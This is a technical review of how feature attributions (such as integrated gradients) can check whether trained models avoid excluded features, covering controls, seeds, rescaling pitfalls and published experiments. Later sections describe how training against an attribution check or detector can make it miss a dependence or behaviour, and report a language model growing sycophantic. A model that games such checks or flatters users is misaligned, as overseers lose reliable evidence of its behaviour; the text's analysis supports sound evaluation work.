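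A feature's share of the total attribution can also rise while its own attribution falls. Suppose income and postcode have attributions of 1.2 and 0.3 in a control model, and 0.3 and 0.1 in the constrained model. Postcode's attribution has dropped by two thirds, but its share has risen from 20% to 25%. The developer should report both the share and the attribution, and divide the attributions by the spread of the model's scores so that shrinking all the scores does not count as success.

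Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report whether attributions are signed, absolute, normalised or thresholded, and what counts as one feature. The definition of a feature changes the share because small errors no longer cancel once their absolute values are taken. If the developer takes absolute values pixel by pixel, a large region of weak positive and negative attributions can add up to a large total. If the developer sums the region first and then takes the absolute value, most of that total cancels, but so does any real dependence whose positive and negative attributions offset each other.

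Some studies count pixels instead of adding attributions. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a chest X-ray classifier that produces its own attribution maps and was trained on images with a tag planted as a shortcut. The most important tenth of the pixels included 74.7% of the tag at first, and 0.2% after training with guidance to avoid the tag. However, a count of the top tenth treats a pixel just below the cut-off the same as one with no attribution.

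### What an uninformative map would score

A region's share of the attribution has to be judged against the region's size, since 30% may be high for one pixel but low for half an image. The simplest reference is the region's share of the image's area. For example, ten of an image's 28 rows would get 36% of an evenly spread attribution. But real attribution maps are uneven, even when they carry no information about the model.

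*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured the reference level instead of calculating it. The networks in the study used ultrasound videos of the heart to estimate the fraction of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Han and Kim generated random maps, applied the same cut-off as for the real ones, and recorded the share that fell inside an expert's outline of the ventricle. This share was 16.4% for adults and 12.4% for children, whose ventricles take up less of the grid. The same raw share from a real map would therefore be further above the random level for a child than for an adult.

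Han and Kim also found that a feature's share of attribution is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. Two networks scored 3.55 and 4.20 times the chance level, a difference of 18%. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle with other pixels from the same video, the first network's estimate changed twice as much as when they replaced an equal area elsewhere, and the second's changed six times as much. They used a different attribution method for each network, neither IG, so part of the mismatch may come from the methods. Still, a developer has no support for reading a 10% share as "a tenth of the decision."

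An untrained network provides another reference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish. It warns that attribution methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, and argues for testing each finding against an explicit alternative. Here, one alternative is that the region would receive the same share of the attribution in an untrained network.

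### Control models, seeds and the limit

Without control models, the developer can learn that postcode has a small share but not whether the constraint made it small. Postcode might have had a small share even with ordinary training, in which case the constraint may not work on the next dataset.

The control models should have the same architecture as the constrained ones. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared models with the same predictions on 24 datasets and found that their attributions mostly agreed within one type of model but much less between types, such as a linear model and one built from decision trees. If a lender compares a constrained neural network with an older linear model, the attributions may differ because of the model type and not the constraint.

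Even two networks with the same architecture and data can differ in their attributions. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that any binary classifier has a counterpart that assigns the same labels but has arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere except near the decision boundary. In practice the differences are smaller. Han and Kim trained one of their networks three times, changing only the seed. The three runs had nearly identical errors, but the share of attribution inside the ventricle was 46%, 52% and 51%.

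*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* reports a wider spread. On the skin-lesion photographs, where the gradient penalty barely affected accuracy, the researchers measured the share of the input gradient that fell on the coloured patches that served as a shortcut. Over five training runs, that share averaged 33.2% without the penalty and 16.6% with it. The standard deviation was 0.2 points without the penalty and 8.7 with it, so a developer who trained only one constrained model could have concluded either that the penalty worked well or that it hardly worked.

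Suppose that a lender allows postcode a share of at most 10% and gets these results from five seeds of each kind:

| Models | Postcode's share in each run | Mean | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 48%, 55%, 41%, 60%, 46% | 50% | 41% to 59% |
| Constrained | 6%, 9%, 7%, 18%, 5% | 9% | 2% to 16% |

The constraint clearly had an effect, since the difference between the means is 41 points, with a 95% interval from about 31 to 51. The constrained mean is below the limit, but its interval extends above it, so the lender cannot yet say that training with the constraint meets the limit on average.

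The lender will deploy only one of these models, so it also needs to check that model on its own. The run with 18% fails regardless of the other runs' results. For a single model, the uncertainty comes from the choice of test inputs, and the lender can estimate it with a bootstrap. It draws a new set of inputs at random from the test set, with replacement, recomputes the share, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the recomputed shares form the interval. This interval doesn't measure variation between training runs, so the lender can't use it to predict the result of the next run.

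### Counterfactual training

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) used IG on nine datasets to check a constraint. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that gets a different decision from the model. For a refused loan application, it could be the same application with a higher income, which the model would approve. Such an explanation is useless to an applicant if it requires a change of age. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore trained networks to be less sensitive to "protected" features, meaning those that people cannot change.

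During training, their method takes an example, picks a different class as the target and follows the network's gradients until the network assigns the changed example to that class. The loss is

*L* = prediction loss + λ_div [*M*(*x*_cf) − *M*(*x*⁺)] + λ_adv × adversarial loss + λ_reg × ridge penalty

*M* is the logit for the target class, *x*_cf is the counterfactual and *x*⁺ is a real member of that class. The term in brackets is small when real members score higher than the network's counterfactuals, which pushes the counterfactuals to be more realistic. The adversarial loss trains the network to keep the original label on slightly changed examples, and the ridge penalty stops the logits in the bracketed term from growing without limit.

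The protection works through the bracketed term. The search leaves a protected feature unchanged, and the method copies that feature's value from the counterfactual into the real example before comparing the two logits. In a linear model, the term changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the two examples in that feature. For age this difference is now zero, so the term strengthens the weights of other features and leaves the weight of age unchanged. The loss does not penalise the use of age, so the method can make age less important only relative to the other features. The proof that it does so assumes a linear classifier whose features are normally distributed and independent within each class, but age and income in census data are not independent.

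Four of the datasets were artificial, with two features each: separate clusters, overlapping clusters, concentric circles and interlocking moons. Four were tables of real data: Adult (census records), California housing (CH), credit card defaults (Cred) and Give Me Some Credit (GMSC). The last was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The protected feature was the first feature in the artificial data, an age variable in the tables, and the top five and bottom five rows of pixels in MNIST.

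For each network, they computed IG from a baseline drawn at random between −1 and 1, rescaled the attributions and ran 100 bootstrap rounds of 2,500 samples each. The control was a normally trained network. The table gives the median sensitivity to the protected feature, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column gives the change in their second measure, which is how hard it is to reverse a decision without changing the protected feature.

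| Dataset | Control | Counterfactual training | Intervals overlap | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | 30.69 [12.92, 629.20] | 0.21 [0.20, 0.22] | No | −16% |
| Overlapping clusters | 24.55 [8.31, 466.26] | 0.59 [0.38, 0.79] | No | −41% |
| Circles (Circ) | 19.20 [6.48, 193.92] | 6.96 [4.88, 20.62] | Yes | −43% |
| Moons | 0.66 [0.53, 0.92] | 0.54 [0.41, 0.68] | Yes | −5% |
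| Adult | 0.74 [0.56, 0.91] | 0.48 [0.41, 0.52] | No | −4%, not significant |
| CH | 0.05 [0.03, 0.09] | 0.04 [0.01, 0.06] | Yes | −44% |
| Cred | 0.20 [0.18, 0.25] | 0.00 [0.00, 0.00] | No | +18% |
| GMSC | 0.16 [0.11, 0.23] | 0.71 [0.58, 0.85] | No | −66% |
| MNIST | 0.35 [0.33, 0.37] | 0.17 [0.16, 0.17] | No | +35% |

Altmeyer and colleagues count seven substantial improvements and two inconclusive results. The intervals support a more modest count of five clear decreases, three cases in which the intervals overlap, and a clear increase on GMSC. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference. An interval for the difference itself would be a sharper test, and Altmeyer and colleagues computed such intervals for the costs. On CH, the control already had a sensitivity of only 0.05, so a low value after training is not evidence that the protection had any effect.

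The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of protecting the feature, because the control lacks the whole method, including the adversarial loss. A network trained with the same loss but no protected feature would show how much of each change came from the protection.

### How standardising changed the numbers

IG values have no fixed range, so Altmeyer and colleagues rescaled them before comparing networks. For the artificial data, with attributions *g*₁ and *g*₂, they divided the absolute attribution of the protected feature by the gap between the larger and the smaller:

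sensitivity = |*g*₁| / |*g*₁ − *g*₂|

This ratio becomes very large when the two attributions are nearly equal. Attributions of 1 and −1 give 0.5, while 1 and 0.97 give 33, although the two features are about equally important in both cases. The very wide intervals for three of the control networks probably come from nearly equal attributions. On a single input, a sensitivity of 30.69 means that the protected feature has about half of the total absolute attribution, and 0.21 means that it has 15% or 21%, depending on the signs of the two attributions. The protected feature's share still falls substantially, but much less than the drop from 30.69 to 0.21 suggests.

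For the other datasets, Altmeyer and colleagues rescaled each set of attributions so that the smallest became 0 and the largest became 1. On Cred, age went from 0.20 to 0.00, and they conclude that their method fully prevented the network from considering age. But the zero shows only that age moved to the bottom of the order. If the attributions to age, income and debt were −2, 0 and 1, rescaling would turn them into 0, 0.67 and 1. Age would get a zero although it contributed most, and income would get 0.67 although it contributed nothing. Taking absolute values first would not solve the problem, since attributions of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 would still give age a zero. To find out whether the network ignores age, a developer would look at the attributions before rescaling.

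The share of attribution avoids both faults. It lies between 0 and 1, it is zero only if every attribution in the group is zero, and when two features nearly tie, each has a share of about half.

### When the two measures disagree

The cost is the total distance a counterfactual has to move from the original input to change the decision, with the protected features held fixed. The reasoning is that if the network relies less on age, the other features have more influence, so a smaller change in them should be enough. Altmeyer and colleagues call this cost an imperfect proxy for sensitivity.

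Even in a linear model, removing a dependence can increase the change an applicant needs to be approved. Suppose the score is age plus income, both standardised, and the model approves scores of zero or above. An applicant with an age of −1 and an income of −1 has to raise income by 2, or by only 1 if the model stops using age. For an applicant with an age of 1 and an income of −2, the required raise grows from 1 to 2, because age was helping. The average effect over all applicants depends on which kind is more common.

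On Cred and MNIST, the IG measure fell but the cost rose. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that more realistic counterfactuals have to travel further, and that this outweighed any benefit from the protection. They add that small, meaningless pixel changes easily fooled the ordinary network on MNIST, so its counterfactuals had a low cost. Their MNIST results help to test this explanation, because counterfactual training raised the cost by 41% even with no protected features, compared with 35% when the rows were protected. The increase therefore has little to do with protecting those rows, and it does not count against the IG result.

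The explanation fits Cred less well. Without protection, counterfactual training lowered the cost by 27%, even though it also aimed for realistic counterfactuals. The cost rose only when age was protected. Age may have been helping those applicants, or the search may have become harder. With age protected, the search succeeded for 74% of cases on the new network and for all of them on the control, and the averages include only the successes. Neither the higher cost nor the rescaled zero establishes whether the network still uses age.

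MNIST digits sit near the centre of the image, so the protected rows are mostly blank in the training data. IG's random baseline fills those rows with noise, and the attributions then measure how the network responds as the noise fades. The halved sensitivity is good evidence that the network reacts less to noise in those rows, but it doesn't show how much this matters for real digits.

The two measures disagree in the opposite direction on GMSC, where the cost fell by 66% but the sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. Altmeyer and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the data violate the assumptions of their proof, other parts of the loss outweighed the protection, or the random baseline does not suit this dataset. If either of the first two is correct, the network did come to rely more on age relative to other features, whereas if the third is correct, the measurement is misleading.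 Repeating the check with the dataset mean as the baseline would help to distinguish these explanations, as would comparing against a control network trained with the same loss but no protection.

The lower cost does not show that the GMSC network met the constraint, because cost can fall while reliance on age rises. Suppose training changes the score from 0.2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 3 to 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, where *x*₁ is age and approval again requires a score of zero or above. For an applicant with average values of both features, the cost falls from 3 to 1 because the boundary is closer, but the share of age rises from 17% to 67%. GMSC was also the only dataset on which counterfactual training substantially reduced accuracy on ordinary test data. A lender who had set a limit on the use of age should treat this network as failing unless a direct test, in which the lender changes age and observes the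 score, shows that it meets the limit. Even a network that passed might have switched to a proxy for age, a limitation that Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge.

### Comparing whole maps

A developer who doesn't know in advance which pixels belong to the excluded feature can't compute that feature's share of the attribution. The developer can instead compare the model's whole attribution map with that of a control model that had no chance to learn the shortcut. Palepu and Beam (2022) did this with chest X-rays in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*.

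They assigned a symbol to each of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart, and stamped symbols on 90% of the training images. On nine in ten of the stamped images, the symbols matched the patient's conditions. On the other stamped images, they used the symbols of the conditions the patient did not have. They trained two kinds of model, each once on the original images and once on the stamped ones. The first was an ordinary image classifier. The second, based on a method called CLIP, learned to match each X-ray with the radiologist's written report, which did not mention the symbols.

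They tested the models on 234 X-rays from another collection, in three versions: without symbols, with a symbol on every image that showed the condition, and with a symbol on every image that did not. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and training images | No symbols | Symbols on positive images | Symbols on negative images |
|---|---|---|---|
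| Classifier, original | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Classifier, stamped | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| CLIP, original | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| CLIP, stamped | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |

The classifier trained on stamped images did as well as the one trained on the originals when tested on images without symbols, but it was wrong almost every time when tested on images with misleading symbols.

Palepu and Beam then computed IG maps with a black baseline, averaging over several noisy copies of each image. They compared maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. Changing the training set altered the ordinary classifier's maps much more than CLIP's. Adding a symbol to the image also changed the classifier's maps greatly, and in the paper's example, the attribution lies almost entirely on the symbols. The CLIP maps were similar in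 both comparisons, so Palepu and Beam conclude that the two CLIP models were functionally similar.

The AUC figures contradict that conclusion. Both the maps and the figures in the table describe the models before any further training, when misleading symbols cut the AUC of the stamped CLIP model from 0.686 to 0.165. The map comparison correctly ranked CLIP as less dependent on the symbols than the classifier, but as a pass-or-fail check it would have passed a model whose AUC falls far below chance when the symbols are misleading.

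Cosine similarity can miss a small region that has a large effect. Suppose one model's attributions are 1 at 5,000 pixels and −0.9 at another 5,000, for a total of 500. A second model has the same attributions plus 5 for each of the 100 pixels in a symbol, which adds another 500. The symbol accounts for half of the second model's total, but the cosine similarity between the two maps is still 0.89.

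A low similarity is ambiguous too, since two models that differ only in their random seeds can have different attribution maps. Palepu and Beam trained one model of each kind. If they had trained several with different seeds, they could have compared the similarity of maps across training sets with the similarity across seeds.

Comparisons of attribution maps should keep the signs, which the share discards. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reported that attributions for trained and untrained networks looked alike. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, traced the result for IG to two choices: ignoring signs, and including pixels whose attribution was zero only because they matched the baseline. Once they corrected both, the maps of the two networks were uncorrelated. Black borders on X-rays would make two models look more similar in the same way if the developer dropped the signs and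 compared how the pixels rank by attribution.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, add a third model, trained to predict the excluded attribute itself. In their X-ray experiment, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex, which has no fixed place in the image. In the training data of the model under test, nearly all the women had fluid and nearly all the men did not. The control model learned from balanced data. The method has four steps:

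1. Divide each image into regions and rank them by average attribution, for all three models.
2. Take each region's median rank over the test images.
3. Remove from the rankings of the tested model and the sex model whatever the control model's ranking can predict.
4. Correlate what remains.

A high correlation means that the tested model's attributions are shifted towards the regions that reveal sex, compared with the control's. On the X-rays, the correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the architecture and the size of the regions, and it fell towards zero as Achara and colleagues balanced the training data. They obtained p-values by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and confidence intervals by resampling the images. Their main experiments used Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from a network's last convolutional layer, but IG can be used instead.

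However, the method compares only locations. If a model detects fluid in the same part of the chest that another model uses to predict sex, this would also produce a correlation, unless the control model uses that part equally.

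## When training and the check use the same measurement

A low attribution is weaker evidence that a model doesn't depend on a feature if the model was trained to minimise that attribution. In Liu and Avci's toxicity classifier, the average attribution to the word "gay" fell to zero, but the loss penalised that attribution directly, so the fall mainly shows that the optimiser worked. The predicted probability that "I am gay" is toxic also fell, which is better evidence that the model had changed because the loss did not directly target that probability.

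The problem affects only passes, because a nonzero attribution proves dependence however the developer trained the model.

Suppose half of a lender's models depend on postcode. With ordinary training, postcode receives a low attribution in every model that ignores it and in 5% of the models that depend on it. A low attribution then raises the probability that a model ignores postcode from 50% to 95%. Suppose instead that training penalises the attribution, and 80% of the dependent models end up with a low attribution. A low attribution then raises the probability only to 56%. The penalty may also have made more models ignore postcode, but the lender cannot assume this, because the check is meant to test it.

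Fel and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the penalty is on the slope of the loss instead of the slope of the score. For a linear model with the squared loss ½(*f* − *y*)², the slope of the loss with respect to postcode is (*f* − *y*) × *w*, the error times the weight of postcode. If the model fits every training label exactly, the error is zero, so the penalty is zero for any weight. A model that used only postcode could therefore have a penalty of zero.

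### Flat at the training examples, steep elsewhere

A penalty on the slope of the score avoids that fault, but it acts only at the training examples. Take the lender whose past applicants all earned exactly the local average, so that *x*₁ = *x*₂ throughout, and suppose training produces

*f*(*x*) = *x*₁ + 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²

The slope in postcode is −(*x*₁ − *x*₂), which is zero for every past applicant, so the gradient penalty is zero. With the means as the baseline, IG also attributes zero to postcode for every past applicant, because *x*₁ = *x*₂ along the whole line from the baseline to the applicant. Expected gradients does the same if its baselines are past applicants. A penalty on any of these attributions would have had no effect, and the model would pass a check on similar applicants.

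For a well-paid applicant from a poor area, with *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = −1, the score is 6.5, whereas a model that used only income would give 2. IG now assigns 5 to income and 1.5 to postcode, which shows that the model depends on postcode.

IG can also miss a dependence when positive and negative slopes along the line cancel. Suppose one hospital stamps its X-rays with a mark of brightness *s* = 0, another uses *s* = 1, and the trained score contains the term 16*s*²(1 − *s*)². This term is zero and flat at both values, so the gradient penalty is zero, but it rises to 1 at *s* = 0.5. With a baseline of 0, IG gives the mark an attribution of zero on every X-ray from either hospital, because the term's rise and fall between 0 and 1 cancel. A mark of brightness 0.5 from a third hospital would get an attribution of 1.

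*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* shows that the penalised quantity can be very misleading. Half of each image was a digit, and the other half was a colour pattern that matched the correct digit in training but a wrong one in testing. One network was trained with a gradient penalty on the colour half, and another was trained to keep its predictions the same when that half changed. On training images, the median gradient in the colour half was 0.0023 for the penalised network and 6.7 for the other, nearly 3,000 times larger. Yet their test accuracies were similar, at 72.5% and 68.1% overall and 46.2% and 47.6% on the worst digit.

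This is partly because the penalty had shrunk the gradients everywhere. The ratio of the gradient in the colour half to the gradient in the digit half was 0.26 for the penalised network and 0.05 for the other. Training with both methods raised accuracy to 96.9%.

These failures can happen unintentionally, but a developer could also cause them deliberately. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* notes that gradient-based attributions are easy to manipulate without changing predictions, so a developer could train a model to pass the attribution check without changing its behaviour.

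### An accuracy gain from irrelevant image regions

If attribution cannot establish whether the model depends on the required feature, a developer might measure accuracy on data where the shortcut fails. An early negative result shows that this can mislead too. Visual question answering models, which answer questions about photographs, often ignored the photograph and gave the most common answer to that type of question. Researchers built a dataset, VQA-CPv2, in which the common answers differ between the training and test data, so that this shortcut fails.

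Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, tried to make models use the photograph. Both measured the gradient of an answer's probability with respect to each image region. HINT penalised the model when its ranking of regions by gradient differed from a ranking based on human attention. SCR penalised it when an unimportant region had a larger gradient for the correct answer than an important one. Both raised test accuracy by eight or nine percentage points.

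In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with wrong importance scores. In one version they reversed the human scores, so that the model learned to use the irrelevant regions. In two others they used random scores, which were fixed in one and redrawn on every pass through the data in the other. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

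| Importance scores | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| From people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The versions of each method differed by at most 0.2 points, compared with a gain of at least eight points. These differences were not statistically significant, though that alone would not prove the versions equal.

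Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to forgetting. HINT and SCR lowered accuracy on the training data from 84.0% to 73.9% and 75.9%, respectively, which suggests that the models had partly forgotten the common answers. Forgetting them helps only if they are wrong in the test data. On a related dataset where the common answers are the same in the training and test data, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test the explanation, the researchers trained a model normally while also training it to give every possible answer a score of zero on 1% of the data. The added training used no information about image regions, and the model reached 48.9% accuracy.

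Training with the human scores moved the gradients somewhat in the intended direction. The region with the largest gradient was one of the three most relevant in 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's, both higher than with the wrong scores. But the accuracy gain did not depend on this change.

Such methods could still work despite this result. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the image features given to these models often lack the relevant information. They found the methods much more effective once they corrected for this.

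An accuracy gain confirms the intended mechanism only if nothing else could have produced it. To check this, the developer needs a control model with the wrong constraint as well as one with no constraint. The unconstrained control alone would have shown only the rise from 40.1% to 48.2%, without showing what caused it. For example, a lender who penalises the use of postcode could train a second model with the same penalty on a randomly chosen feature instead. If both models improve equally on applicants whose income and postcode disagree, the improvement did not come from constraining postcode.

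### Penalising the largest slope nearby

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* argues that the gradient at a training example is a poor training signal because it is fragile: in a highly nonlinear network, a tiny change to the excluded features can change the slope drastically. The paper therefore penalises the largest slope in a whole region around each example:

*L* = prediction loss + λ × max ‖*m* ⊙ ∇*f*(*x* + *m* ⊙ ξ)‖

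As in the gradient penalty, the mask *m* marks the excluded features and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so only the excluded features change and the penalty includes only their slopes. The maximum is over all changes ξ of size at most ε. For the lender's model above, the slope in postcode is zero at every past applicant but reaches ε when postcode moves by ε, so this penalty is positive even though the ordinary gradient penalty is zero.

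If the score's slope with respect to the excluded features is at most δ throughout the region, then by the mean value theorem, changing those features by up to ε changes the score by at most δε. The paper derives a looser limit by assuming that a bound on the slope also bounds how fast the slope changes. That assumption is false in general, and the δε limit does not need it.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for complex networks, so the paper uses three approximations. The first takes the worst of several random changes, the second follows gradients to search for a bad change, and the third computes an upper limit with interval arithmetic. Only the upper limit can guarantee that no change in the region has a larger effect. As printed, all three formulas measure how far the slope moves from its value at the example rather than the size of the slope. They would not penalise a constant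 slope, so a developer should follow the objective instead.

The table compares accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as a particular digit or type of lesion. "Combined" is the best earlier method, which uses the gradient penalty together with training on changes to the excluded features.

| Dataset | No constraint | Gradient penalty | Combined | Random changes | Search | Upper limit |
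|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Skin photographs, planted patch | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Film reviews, planted name | 0.1% | 64.7% | – | 74.0% | 83.0% | – |
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The upper-limit version is clearly better on Decoy MNIST. On skin lesions, it beats the combined method by only 0.6 points, but its standard deviation between runs was 9.2 points. The random version varied by 29 points on plant leaves.

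The paper also reports how widely the slopes in the excluded features can range when those features change, which is close to what the new penalty minimises. On the skin photographs with a planted patch, this range was about 2,900 for the combined method and 1.3 for the upper-limit version, but worst-group accuracy was only eight points higher for the upper-limit version. On the skin lesions, a developer who compared methods by this range alone would have wrongly chosen the plain gradient penalty. It had the smallest range, 0.0017 compared with 0.90 for the upper-limit version, but its worst-group accuracy was 8.5 points lower. Its range was almost as small for the features the network was supposed to use, so the network had become insensitive to everything.

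Other experiments in the paper gave results similar to those on visual question answering. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of the older methods hardly changed with the share of training images that had masks, but it fell quickly when the penalty on large parameters moved away from its tuned value. Much of their benefit therefore seems to have come from general smoothing. The upper-limit version needed no such penalty and failed only when there were no masks. Putting the masks in the wrong place also reduced the new method's accuracy, whereas reversing the scores in HINT and SCR did not reduce theirs. This is good evidence that the new method's gains depend on which features the developer marks.

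Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, raise a similar objection to methods that train a network to give matching attribution maps for an image and its mirror image. The two maps can match even when the network uses different evidence for each image. Jiao and colleagues instead rank image regions by how the output responds when the network sees only some of them, and train the network to keep that ranking the same. This raised the stability of the attributions from 0.14 to 0.27 on one network. On two others, it raised accuracy on transformed images, which the training targets less directly, by 0.55 and 0.33 percentage points.

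### Penalising reliance on an internal concept

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied an attribution penalty to a concept inside the network. They split the network at one layer into an encoder, which produces a list of activations *z*, and a readout *s*(*z*), which turns them into a score. They represented the concept by a direction *v* of length 1 in the space of activations. For the background in their bird photographs, they placed 64 birds on both land and water and took the average difference between the two sets of activations. The loss is

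*L* = prediction loss + λ × average of ν(*z*, *v*)²

where ν is the attribution of the score to the concept. It can be the plain gradient along *v*, the gradient times the amount of the concept in *z*, or IG:

ν(*z*, *v*) = ⟨*z*, *v*⟩ × ∫₀¹ ⟨∇*s*(*z*_α), *v*⟩ dα

Here ⟨*z*, *v*⟩ is the amount of the concept in *z*, and *z*_α is *z* with that amount multiplied by α and everything else unchanged. Only this amount changes along the path, so by completeness the attribution equals the change in the score when the concept is removed from *z*. The penalty can fall because the readout stops using the concept or because the encoder stops representing it along *v*, and a low value does not show which happened.

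Worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs rose from about chance to at least 93%. This is stronger evidence than a low penalty, because the test used different birds and measured whether the network named them correctly. Accuracy also depended on the choice of direction. In an experiment with a fixed encoder, the direction described above gave about 90%, while a direction from a classifier trained to detect the background gave about 80%. Accuracy fell further as the researchers moved away from the better direction, whereas in visual question answering the wrong regions had worked just as well as the right ones.

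The researchers then asked whether a detector could still read the background from the activations. They distinguish five levels:

- the original detector still works;
- a new linear detector works at the same layer;
- a new nonlinear detector works there;
- a detector works at another layer;
- only a separate model can detect the concept from the input or output.

With the penalty at the last layer, the original detector kept working under three of the penalties. But under the penalties that gave the highest accuracy, both it and a new nonlinear detector fell towards chance, which suggests that the network had largely stopped encoding the background at that layer. With the penalty at an earlier layer, worst-group accuracy was between 85.9% and 93.8%, and the original detector's AUC was at least 0.98 under every penalty. The representation of the background can shift during training, so the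 researchers recomputed the direction every 100 steps to keep the penalty aligned with it.

In their language-model experiment, they measured sycophancy as the share of answers a model changes after a user challenges them. The model, OLMo 3, became more sycophantic during preference training, in which it learns from pairs of replies to favour the better one. The cause was hard to find in the data. Another language model judged fewer than 1% of the examples sycophantic, and removing 30,000 pairs that matched the sycophancy direction reduced the behaviour only slightly.

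Fel and colleagues instead penalised the sycophancy direction's effect on the model's preference between the two replies, measured as the gradient times the amount of the concept. Sycophancy stayed near its level before preference training, and the model kept nearly all the gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, but penalties based on other attributions did not. The original detector's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly fitted linear detector separated sycophantic from firm replies perfectly throughout training. The model therefore still encoded the concept, and the small decline affected only the old detector.

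Training against a detector can make it miss an unwanted behaviour without removing the behaviour. Fel and colleagues therefore measured sycophancy by counting changed answers, rather than treating a low penalty or a detector that no longer finds the behaviour as proof that it has gone. In another experiment, they trained one readout to use the saw in photographs of chainsaws and another to use the wood, and checked both by masking parts of the photographs.

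### Choosing a measurement that training did not use

In all these cases, the more informative evidence came from a measurement outside the training objective. How far outside depends on what the developer penalised:

| What training penalised | What a low value leaves open | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients at the training examples | Steep slopes between or beyond them | IG on inputs where the features disagree |
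| IG with one baseline | Cancelling slopes, and dependence away from the training data | Changing the feature and recording the score |
| The reading of an internal detector | A changed representation of the concept | A newly fitted detector, and the behaviour itself |

If training penalized the gradient at the input, IG is a partly independent check, because it also includes gradients along the rest of the line from the baseline to the input. If training penalized IG itself, switching to a second baseline helps less than it seems to. In the lender's model above, postcode would get an attribution of zero for every past applicant, with any other past applicant as the baseline.

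Selection can make a measurement unreliable in the same way as a penalty. If a lender trains twenty models without penalising attributions and deploys the one with the lowest attribution to postcode, the choice favours models in which IG understates the dependence on postcode. The lender should choose the penalty strength and the final model by other criteria, such as accuracy on held-out applicants, and keep the pass-or-fail measurement out of both training and selection.

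## Tests on models whose dependence is known

A measurement that the developer kept out of training can still be wrong. Researchers estimate how often by running the attribution method on models built to have a known dependence on a feature, then counting two kinds of error. A false alarm is a high attribution to a feature that the model does not use, and a miss is a low attribution to one that it does. A lender checking that a model ignores postcode could reject a model that does ignore it because of a false alarm, or approve one that uses it because of a miss.

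Exact IG gives zero to any feature that never changes the output, so strictly it can't raise a false alarm. Researchers still report false alarms because they count a feature as unused if one particular change to it, such as blanking it out, leaves the model's decisions the same. A model can pass that test and still respond to the feature somewhere on the line from the baseline to the input. The error counts therefore depend on how each study decided which features its models use.

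### Binding rules planted in molecules

McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, studied networks that predict which molecules bind to a protein. The true reasons for binding are rarely known, so they invented 16 rules for it. Under one rule, a molecule binds if it contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring, which are common groups of atoms. They labelled molecules from a public database by each rule, with equal numbers of molecules for every combination of present and absent groups, and trained two kinds of network on the labels.

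Their baseline was a molecule with every feature set to zero. They added it to the training data, labelled as binding half the time, so that the networks gave it a neutral probability of 0.5. They scored IG by an "attribution AUC", the probability that an atom named in the rule ranks above another atom in the same molecule. A random ranking would score 0.5. For a group that the rule requires to be absent, they first reversed the signs of the attributions. The table gives this score for four rules, on all of which both kinds of network classified held-out molecules with an AUC of at least 0.99.

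| Rule | Attribution AUC, graph convolution network | Attribution AUC, message passing network |
|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No primary amine | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A low attribution AUC can mean either that IG credited the wrong atoms or that the network used the wrong atoms. The labels can't distinguish these cases because they record what the network should have learned. McCloskey and colleagues therefore altered molecules at the atoms that IG had unexpectedly credited. One molecule with an amine, an ether and a phenyl ring had a predicted probability of 0.97, and IG credited atoms in some other rings. The researchers changed those atoms and put an extra carbon between them and the amine. The molecule still satisfied the rule, but its predicted probability fell to 0.20. They found at least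 one such failure for every rule without a high attribution AUC.

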